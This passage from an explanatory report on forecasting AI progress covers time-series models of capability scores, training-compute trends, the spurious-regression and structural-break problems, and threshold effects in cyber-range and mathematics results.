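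Costs from later years provide a stricter test. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts for 2019 with what energy technologies cost that year. The statistical models, which extrapolated costs over time or against installed capacity, captured the actual costs more often than experts did. But the middle forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies because progress was faster than the past trend, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Six energy technologies over at most ten years are a small sample, and their costs are correlated, so this could be one surprise counted several times. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that renewable costs have so far typically stayed within the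 method's 95% intervals, although Farmer helped develop the method.

### Whether capability behaves like cost

The logarithm of a cost has no lower limit and the ECI has no upper limit, and both can follow a roughly straight line for years. They may also be similarly noisy. The ECI frontier gained 3.8, 17.5 and 15.0 points in the years ending June 2024, 2025 and 2026. The standard deviation of these gains is about 0.6 times their average. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the same ratio is about 0.5 for transistors, 0.55 for hard drives and 1.5 for solar panels. Three yearly gains give only a rough estimate, but they don't suggest that AI progress is exceptionally erratic.

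Unlike costs, however, a frontier of best scores can't get worse, and it may also advance more abruptly. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied electronic components using about 1.74 million product records. For each of 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, the paper took a value near the top of each year's products, tracked its running maximum, and counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of the episodes of substantial advance, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement on average.

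Starting every window with a large gain inflates that last figure, since even random gains would look concentrated in the first year. The short episodes are still a problem for the random walk with drift. If a frontier usually stands still and occasionally leaps, the average change may predict progress over a decade but miss in almost every year, and normally distributed errors describe the changes badly. For 204 capabilities, adding data on the range of products and the competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts based on the frontier's own history.

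The ECI has been smoother than this, with gains of at least 1.96 points in each of the last nine quarters. It combines many benchmarks, and several companies compete to set the record, so one advance rarely dominates. The frontier on a single benchmark could look much more like the pattern in electronic components.

A total can also change slope when its components follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no long-term decline. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so they expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A random walk fitted only to the total would not predict the slowdown, even though each component continues on its own trend. An index that combines skills improving at different rates could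 change slope in the same way.

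## Training compute as a series and as a predictor

All the forecasts so far used only past scores. Training compute might add an early signal, and its record is much longer than the ECI's.

### The record and its trend

Epoch AI fits its long-run trend to 428 notable models released since 2010, which are models that set a record on a recognised benchmark, have many users or meet similar criteria. When a developer doesn't publish the compute figure, researchers can estimate it from the hardware. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", does this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its developers trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed, the total was

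2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 = 5 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting the operations directly gives 4.7 × 10^17. Estimates don't always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

The record runs from 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP for a small network in May 2010 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Three models (Grok 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5) account for more than half of the raw FLOP in the record, so a least-squares fit to the raw values would depend almost entirely on them. Forecasters therefore take the logarithm of compute, as they do for the time horizon. A factor-of-two error is then the same size for a small model as for a large one.

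A log-linear fit to the training compute of all notable models gives growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the headline above the same chart gives 4.4x. Growth at the frontier matters more here. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at 5x a year for language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over three years, that interval compounds to an increase of between 64-fold and 216-fold.

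Compute growth has had breaks too. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* examines models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, up to May 2024. A trend line with a break fits their compute much better than a single line. Growth slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018, though the 80% interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The 4.2x estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3x. Excluding them but letting the trend's level change at the break, along with its slope, raises it to 4.8x. Compute growth for language models slowed around mid-2020, after they caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

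### OpenAI's 2018 extrapolation

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The table extends the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and compares the projected compute with the largest known run at each later date.

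| Date | Largest known run | Actual FLOP | Extrapolated FLOP | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 290 times |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^28 | 3,900 times |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 48,000 times |

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend implied nine doublings of training compute between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but the compute used in the largest run had doubled only once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

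The starting point is uncertain. Epoch AI's current list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 230 times less than OpenAI's chart implies. Even from this lower figure, the extrapolation for July 2025 is about 200 times too high. The fast early growth was real and did not depend on the AlphaGo Zero estimate. In the same list, compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet and GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, before growth slowed.

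OpenAI had warned that past trends can't show how long growth will continue, and that cost would eventually limit it. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. At tenfold annual growth, a $5 million purchase would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, or about a year later if chips delivered 50% more computation per dollar each year. The trend broke long before reaching this limit, which was still years away in 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments had been small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could grow them quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

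The slower trend, growth of 4x to 5x a year, has been more accurate. Epoch AI estimated that rate from data up to May 2024. Extrapolated from GPT-3, it puts the largest training run in July 2025 between 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 4's compute falls between those figures. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have been much less certain, because growth up to then had been 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

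### An AR model with an outside variable

To use compute in a score forecast, the forecaster adds it to the AR equation:

x_t = c + a x_(t-1) + b z_(t-k) + e_t

Here x_t is the score, z_(t-k) is the logarithm of training compute k quarters earlier, and b is the number of points that a one-unit rise in z adds to the next score. Statisticians call this an ARX model. The X stands for "exogenous", meaning that z comes from outside the series.

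A forecast h quarters ahead requires the value of z from h - k quarters in the future. If k is at least as large as h, the forecaster already has that value. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict compute as well, and extending its trend doesn't improve the forecast. At 5x a year, the base-10 logarithm of compute rises by 0.175 every quarter, so the compute term adds the same amount of growth each quarter, as a drift term could. Lafond and colleagues had the same problem with production figures. Compute improves the forecast only if it departs from its trend and the forecaster finds out early.

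### Spurious regression

The forecaster also has to estimate b, and two rising series can appear closely related even when they are not. In 1974, the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks and regressed one on the other. The usual test showed a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. A random walk stays above or below its average for long stretches, so two of them often seem to move together or in opposite directions. The test counts every period in such a stretch as independent evidence. When both series also drift upwards, a close fit is almost guaranteed.

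Regressing the quarterly ECI frontier on the logarithm of the compute used in the largest training run to date gives an R² of 0.78. Each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 17 ECI points, and the estimate is 5.6 standard errors from zero. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's list, where the largest run to date was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the first three quarters of 2023, 5.0 × 10^25 from then until the end of 2024, 3.5 × 10^26 in the first half of 2025, and 5.0 × 10^26 in the third quarter of 2025.

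Regressing the same scores on the quarter number instead of compute gives a higher R², 0.88. Differencing the compute and score series removes most of what they share through their trends, and the R² between the quarterly changes is 0.04, with a slightly negative slope. Compute rose in only three of those ten quarters, and its effect could be delayed, so this doesn't prove that compute doesn't matter. But the R² of 0.78 is almost no evidence that it does. The two records also mostly belong to different models. GPT-4 held both, but Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4, which set the later compute records, never held the ECI record at the end of a quarter.

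### Cointegration

Some trending series really do belong together. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if a fixed combination of them, such as x_t - βz_t, is stationary. Each can wander without limit, but the gap between them keeps returning to its usual size. The forecaster can then use the gap:

x_t - x_(t-1) = c + g (x_(t-1) - α - βz_(t-1)) + e_t

The expression in brackets is the gap between the last score and the score normally expected from compute. If g is -0.25 and the score is 6 points too low, the model adds 1.5 points to the next forecast to close part of the gap. Differencing alone would discard this information. To test for cointegration, the forecaster checks whether the gap has a unit root, which is even harder with 11 quarters than testing the ECI was with 14.

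Scores and compute may also not be cointegrated, because better software keeps raising the score that a given amount of compute supports. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, as Epoch AI estimates, software supplies slightly more than half of the combined growth on a log scale. Adding a steady trend to the equation accounts for this only if software improves at a steady pace. If software progress has lasting shocks of its own, the gap between score and compute will wander too. Measuring efficiency directly would solve this, but researchers infer efficiency largely from how capable models are for their compute, so using it to explain capability is partly circular.

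### The missing figures

The compute series is also hard to build because developers have stopped publishing how much training compute they use. Costa audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed, meaning their developers don't release the trained model for download. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems had both.

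The gaps in the compute data depend on who built a model and when. A forecaster who drops incomplete rows is left with a few older systems and can only estimate how compute affected capability in an earlier period. The worked example has the same problem. Of the eight models that held the ECI record at the end of a quarter up to September 2025, Epoch AI's list has compute figures for the first three (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and for none of the reasoning models that followed.

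Filling in missing compute figures with guesses can be circular. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines whether extra compute explains the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model that Anthropic announced in 2026. Its only figure for the model's training compute is a commentator's speculation of about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. That is roughly what Epoch AI's trend predicts, so it can't show whether the training run was above the trend.

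A developer's total computing capacity may be a better substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading developers. The estimates don't depend on what a company discloses about each model, but they combine the computing used for training, research and serving users.

### What chip orders can reveal

The best argument for compute as a predictor is that its supply is visible in advance. Data centre construction and hardware investment both provide information that past benchmark scores don't contain. *Trends in AI* reports that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI follows construction through permits and satellite images. The largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial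 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that investment in hardware reflects the judgment of people who stand to lose money if they are wrong.

*Slowdown After 2028* bases a forecast on such plans. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. A site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Raw computing speed would grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year, slower than the trend of 5x a year.

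Other supply figures also point to slower growth. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total capacity has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022. If the largest training runs keep growing at 5x, their share of that capacity rises by about half every year. That can continue for a while, because others hold much of the capacity, but not indefinitely. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take a larger share over the next few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will also slow because larger projects take longer to complete. An AR model fitted to past scores could not anticipate these constraints.

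However, the effect on a one-year forecast is small. If compute growth dropped from 5x to 3.55x a year, and the doubtful slope of 17 points per tenfold increase held, the ECI would gain about 2.5 points less over the year. That is well within the ±7.1 points of the random walk based on the last nine changes. Supply data are more useful for forecasting a gradual slowdown over several years than for forecasting a jump.

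### What a unit of compute buys

The main argument against compute as a predictor is that the same amount produces very different capability in different models. The next table combines Epoch AI's compute figures with capability estimates from Ho and colleagues. One unit on the estimates' original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
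| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 1.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.09 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.51 |

Sixteen months of better methods let GPT-4o mini slightly outscore GPT-4 with about a third of the training compute. GPT-4.5 used about six times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored lower, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could spend far more computation on each answer. The two models were released three days apart, so the date can't explain the difference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing. A forecaster relying on training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

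Training has also changed. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns from rewards for good answers in reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a model's error in predicting text can forecast its strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A single FLOP total adds the two stages together, although an operation in one may improve capability more than an operation in the other.

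Inference compute also needs its own measure, because counting chips can miss much of its growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. That is under a fifth of Grok 4's total and about a fortieth of what the Abilene site could support. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. A forecaster who expected advances only from record training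 runs would have missed the ones that came from these smaller runs.

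## What a jump does to a linear forecast

A forecaster without compute data still has the past scores, but with few exceptions, no weighted sum of them can signal a jump in advance.

### The argument from innovations

The argument has two premises:

1. If an AR model's weights minimise the expected squared error, the innovation is uncorrelated with every past value in the forecast.
2. A jump reaches the series as a large innovation.

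If some weighted sum of those past values helped predict a jump beyond what the forecast already captured, adding a small multiple of it to the forecast would reduce the squared error, so the original weights could not have been the best.

The first premise, which appears in the derivation of the Yule–Walker equations, also holds for a model of the changes if the changes are stationary. Weights estimated from 13 changes won't be exactly the best ones, so the errors will be partly predictable, but that is too little data to identify the predictable part.

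The second premise is almost true by the definition of a jump. But a jump can take more than one quarter. The ECI frontier gained 6.64 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.03 in the fourth, and a model that carries part of each forecast error into its next forecast would have predicted some of the second gain.

A linear forecast can account for jumps on average without predicting when any of them will happen. Suppose an index normally gains 2 points a quarter, but in one quarter out of twenty, at random, it gains 12. The best forecast is always a gain of 2.5 points. This is half a point too high in a normal quarter and 9.5 points too low in a quarter with a jump, so the errors average zero.

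### Nonlinear rules and other series

Values can be uncorrelated and still be predictable. Take a series that starts at 0.2 and follows the rule

x_t = 4 x_(t-1) (1 - x_(t-1))

The sequence 0.2, 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on follows a fixed rule: each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Over a long record its autocorrelations are all zero, so the best linear forecast is always the mean, 0.5. A forecaster who knows the rule can calculate the next value exactly.

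Such a rule is hard to find in a short record. At the end of 2024, a forecaster could have noticed that whenever the ECI frontier gained more than 3 points in a quarter, it gained more than 5 in the next. This rule had held both times it could be tested, but it failed the next three times. With only one jump in the record, many rules fit it equally well, and most of them fit by chance.

Using other series is a better way to forecast a jump, because an innovation is unpredictable only from the values the forecaster used. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, under a name that implied a stronger version would follow. The full o1 came out in December and scored 6.9 points higher than the preview on the ECI. A forecaster who knew about the preview had a reason to expect another large gain, although nothing in the earlier scores pointed to one.

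### Errors after a level shift

Suppose a series with no noise rises permanently by J in one quarter and otherwise keeps its old pace. Every forecast made before the rise is too low by J for that quarter and all later ones. The error in forecasts made after the rise depends on the model.

A random walk with drift starts from the latest value, so its next forecast after a jump is correct if the drift estimate stays the same. If the forecaster re-estimates the drift from n changes that include a jump of J points, the estimate rises by J/n and the forecasts become slightly too high. For a jump of 6 points among 13 quarterly changes, this adds 0.46 points a quarter, or 1.8 points over a year.

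Suppose a series jumps from its mean μ to μ + J and stays there. A stationary AR(1) model with mean μ and weight a then forecasts μ + aJ for the next quarter, which is too low by (1 - a)J. The same error recurs every quarter, because each new forecast again falls back towards the old mean. Forecasts for h quarters ahead are too low by (1 - a^h)J, which approaches J as h grows.

An AR(1) model fitted to changes errs in the opposite direction. The last change was J above average, so the forecast of the next change is aJ above average, and the forecast level is too high by aJ. A quarter later, the latest change is normal again and so is the next forecast. But a long-range forecast made just after the jump adds up all the predicted excess changes:

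aJ + a²J + a³J + ... = aJ / (1 - a)

The invented index from the first section has a trend of 2 points a quarter. The level shift takes it to 110 in the third quarter, 6 points above that trend. The table shows forecasts made in that quarter. Both AR models use a weight of 0.6, close to the Yule–Walker estimates for the ECI's deviations from its trend line (0.59) and for its changes (0.55).

| Quarter | Actual | Random walk with drift | AR(1) around the old trend | AR(1) on changes |
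|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 | 112 | 112 | 109.6 | 115.6 |
| Q5 | 114 | 114 | 110.2 | 119.8 |
| Q6 | 116 | 116 | 111.3 | 123.1 |
| Q7 | 118 | 118 | 112.8 | 125.8 |

The overshoot in the last column eventually reaches 9 points, half as much again as the jump itself.

The random walk recovers this well only if the jump is real. If the reading of 110 was an outlier and the index returns to 106 in the fourth quarter, the random walk's forecast is 6 points too high and the forecast from the AR(1) model on changes is 9.6 points too high. The model that reverts to the old trend is then the most accurate, with an error of 3.6 points.

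### Errors after a change of slope

Now suppose the pace rises from 2 points a quarter to 5 and stays there, so the index goes 100, 102, 107, 112, 117, 122. The next table shows how far each one-quarter-ahead forecast falls short if the forecaster keeps the old drift, trend and weights. The last column shows the twice-differenced model.

| Quarter | Random walk with drift | AR(1) around the old trend | AR(1) on changes | Latest change repeats |
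|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Q4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Q5 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Q6 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

When the pace of improvement changes, the random walk no longer recovers and keeps missing by 3 points every quarter, or by 12 on a forecast for a year ahead. Re-estimating the drift corrects this only slowly. If the record holds 13 quarterly changes at the old pace, adding a year at the new pace closes less than 25% of the gap between the estimated drift and the new pace.

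The AR(1) model on changes does better here because it carries 60% of any surprising change into the next quarter, which is also why it overshot after the level shift. The right share would have been zero after the level shift and 100% after the change of slope. The best weight therefore depends on which kind of jump is more common, and fitting it to the ECI means estimating that from a single example.

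### The reasoning models of 2024

In the ECI data, the frontier gained 3.81 points over the five quarterly changes up to the second quarter of 2024, an average drift of 0.76 points per quarter. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, a random walk with that drift forecasts 131.5 for the fourth quarter. The actual frontier score was 142.67, set by o1, so the forecast was 11.1 points too low.

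The 90% interval ran from 126.1 to 137.0. With Student's t distribution and only five changes, the model's probability of a score as high as o1's was about 0.6%. With a normal distribution, it would have been below 1 in 100,000.

At the old drift of 3.05 points a year, 11.1 points equal 3.7 years of progress. The same score was only about 1.3 years ahead of the line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1, that line was at 134.3, which is 8.4 points below the score, and was rising by about 6.4 points a year.

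Most of the difference comes from the rate. Dividing the full 11.1 points by 6.4 points per year instead of 3.05 reduces 3.7 years to 1.7, and the line's higher expected score accounts for the rest. The old drift was low partly because it depends only on its two endpoints, and GPT-4 scored about 3 points above Epoch AI's line while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 1 point below it.

The line also includes five non-reasoning records set after June 2024, which a forecaster at that date could not have seen. They show that non-reasoning models were improving faster too. Their best score rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 a year up to GPT-4.5. In December 2024 the best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.16, already 3.6 points above the random walk's forecast. So about a third of the forecast error might have occurred without reasoning models, although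 the 90% interval for Gemini's score is wide (124.3 to 136.9). For what reasoning models added, 1.3 years is a better estimate than 3.7 years, which describes how surprised the forecaster would have been.

The break combined a level shift with a change of slope. Epoch AI's two lines are 4.7 points apart on September 12, 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The reasoning line then climbs at 14 points a year instead of 6. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves and found both a step and a faster trend on three of its four measures. It also notes that developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the data can't isolate the effect of reasoning itself.

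At the end of 2024, a forecaster could not have known how much of the change would last. The possible assumptions led to very different forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Assumption at the end of 2024 | Forecast for Q4 2025 |
|---|---|
| One-off level shift, old drift of 0.76 continues | 145.7 |
| Drift re-estimated from all seven changes | 152.1 |
| Latest change of 6.03 repeats | 166.8 |
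| Actual score | 155.1 |

The re-estimated drift came closest, but partly by luck. It was an average over three quarters without progress and two quarters of exceptional progress, which happened to be near the new pace.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Some jumps depend on how researchers score the answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, did poorly at simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

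A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models' scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two metrics that gave each answer either full credit or none.

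The jumps still matter despite this reply, because a person who needs a correct sum can't use one that is nearly correct. But the reply does give forecasters a reason to look for a measure that changes before the headline score does.

Long tasks work the same way. If a task has 50 steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing is p^50. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises that chance from 8% to 61%. In the table, the failure rate per step halves each period.

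| Period | Failure rate per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28.2% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 53.3% |
| 6 | 0.625% | 73.1% |

A random walk with drift fitted to the first three success rates, p^50, forecasts 11.5% for the fourth period, far below the actual 28.2%. The logarithm of the failure rate, 1 − p, falls along a straight line throughout, so a forecaster who extrapolates that line and then calculates p^50 gets every value right.

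Real agents can often recover from mistakes, which moves the threshold. If an agent can retry each failed step once, increasing p from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 13% to 61%.

### From no successes to every run

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A model has to exploit the vulnerabilities in a range in sequence, so its chance of finishing is roughly the product of its chances of completing each step. On one 32-step range, Claude Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Ten attempts per version are too few to rule out that the two were equally good.

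The change was much larger on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models solved it in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

No AR model could have forecast this jump from earlier success rates. A record of zeros has no variance, so its autocorrelations are undefined, and the natural forecast is another zero. Taking the logit of the rates doesn't help, because it is infinite at 0% and 100%.

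With only a few runs, the change can also look more complete than it was. If a model fails all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper limit). If another succeeds in all 12, its true rate could be as low as 78%. On a 50-step chain, those success rates correspond to per-step failure rates of 3% and 0.5%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

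The success rate also can't show any progress beyond 100%. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a successful run, and both still fell by more than 60% between the two Astra models:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
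| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The metric probably doesn't explain the whole jump. AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The security company Irregular also found a sharp improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra on challenges graded by difficulty. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the top category. The graded challenges therefore showed a large but partial improvement, while the single range showed a change from total failure to total success.

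The result is limited evidence about real attacks because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. It is still instructive for forecasters because AISI was surprised despite having much more information than a series of scores. Its chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer, and Thesis9 reports that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year.

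### Counting solved mathematics problems

The largest recent departure from a stationary record came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had more than four.

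The simplest stationary model for such a count is the Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number in a period is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

e^(-λ) λ^k / k!

According to the record, there were at most 31 resolutions in the 34 years to 2025, so the expected number in half a year, λ, is at most 0.46. The probability of 32 or more in half a year is then about 3 × 10^-47. Even if the normal rate had been four a year, the fastest pace observed, the probability would have been about 2 × 10^-27.

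An older estimate implies a rate similar to the long record before 2026. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof followed an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years, so a problem's chance of falling in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has been open. For 100 open problems, that half-life implies 0.35 resolutions in six months, though AI Impacts warned that various biases probably distorted the result.

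Probabilities as small as 10^-47 show that the model was wrong, but they don't measure how surprised a sensible forecaster should have been. A forecaster who had allowed a 1% chance of a hundredfold rise in the rate would have put the probability of at least 32 resolutions at about 1%, because such a total is very likely at the higher rate. Almost all of the forecast probability of extreme outcomes comes from the chance of such a break, which the forecaster can't estimate from the stationary record.

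The resolutions were not independent either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day in October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the count depended on both the model's ability and one company's decision to try so many at once.

A count of solved problems also has a threshold. In an invented example, the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and an AI system solves every problem below its capability. If capability rises steadily from 7 to 11, one unit every six months, the number solved goes from 0 to 2, 16, 50 and 84. The last two six-month periods each add 34 solutions, although capability rises at a constant rate. A burst of solutions is therefore not by itself evidence of a burst in capability.

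There were warnings in other series. In 2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Epoch AI then judged it likely, on its *FrontierMath* page for a new set of open problems, that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain but mathematically deep.

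These signs pointed in the right direction but gave little idea of the scale. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported that, so far that year, AI had helped solve only three problems from several well-known lists. A forecaster extrapolating from those three would have expected more solutions by December, but probably not hundreds of results in one day less than two months later.

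## Detecting a break and allowing for the next one

After a surprise, a forecaster has to decide whether the old model still applies. Statistical tests are good at detecting breaks that lie well in the past, but they are weakest when only one or two new values have arrived, which is when the decision matters most.

### Testing a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It requires a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits one model to the whole record, then fits the same model separately to the values before and after the date. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

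F = ((S_0 - S_1) / k) / (S_1 / (n - 2k))

Here S_0 is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S_1 is the sum from the two separate fits, k is the number of coefficients in each fit, and n is the number of values.

For the ECI, the natural date to test for a break is the third quarter of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The simplest model of the 13 quarterly changes is a constant average, so k is 1. The average change was 0.76 points before that quarter and 4.06 from then on. Splitting the record there reduces the sum of squared errors from 63.02 to 29.55, which gives F = 12.5. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 4.84, so the test rejects a constant pace.

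### Choosing the date after seeing the data

A forecaster who doesn't know the date can calculate F for every possible one. The highest value for the ECI is at a different quarter:

| First quarter of the new pace | F |
|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 10.2 |
| Q2 2024 | 22.7 |
| Q3 2024 | 12.5 |
| Q4 2024 | 2.7 |
| Q1 2025 | 0.5 |

The best-fitting break falls in the quarter when Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record by 3.5 points, one quarter before the reasoning models appeared. The data therefore date the break only to within a quarter or two.

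Picking the highest F also makes a break look more certain than it is. There are ten dates to try if each side must have at least two changes. If the pace never changed, each date would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out thresholds that allow for the search. In a long series, searching the middle 70% of dates for a change in the average raises the 5% threshold from 3.84 to about 8.7.

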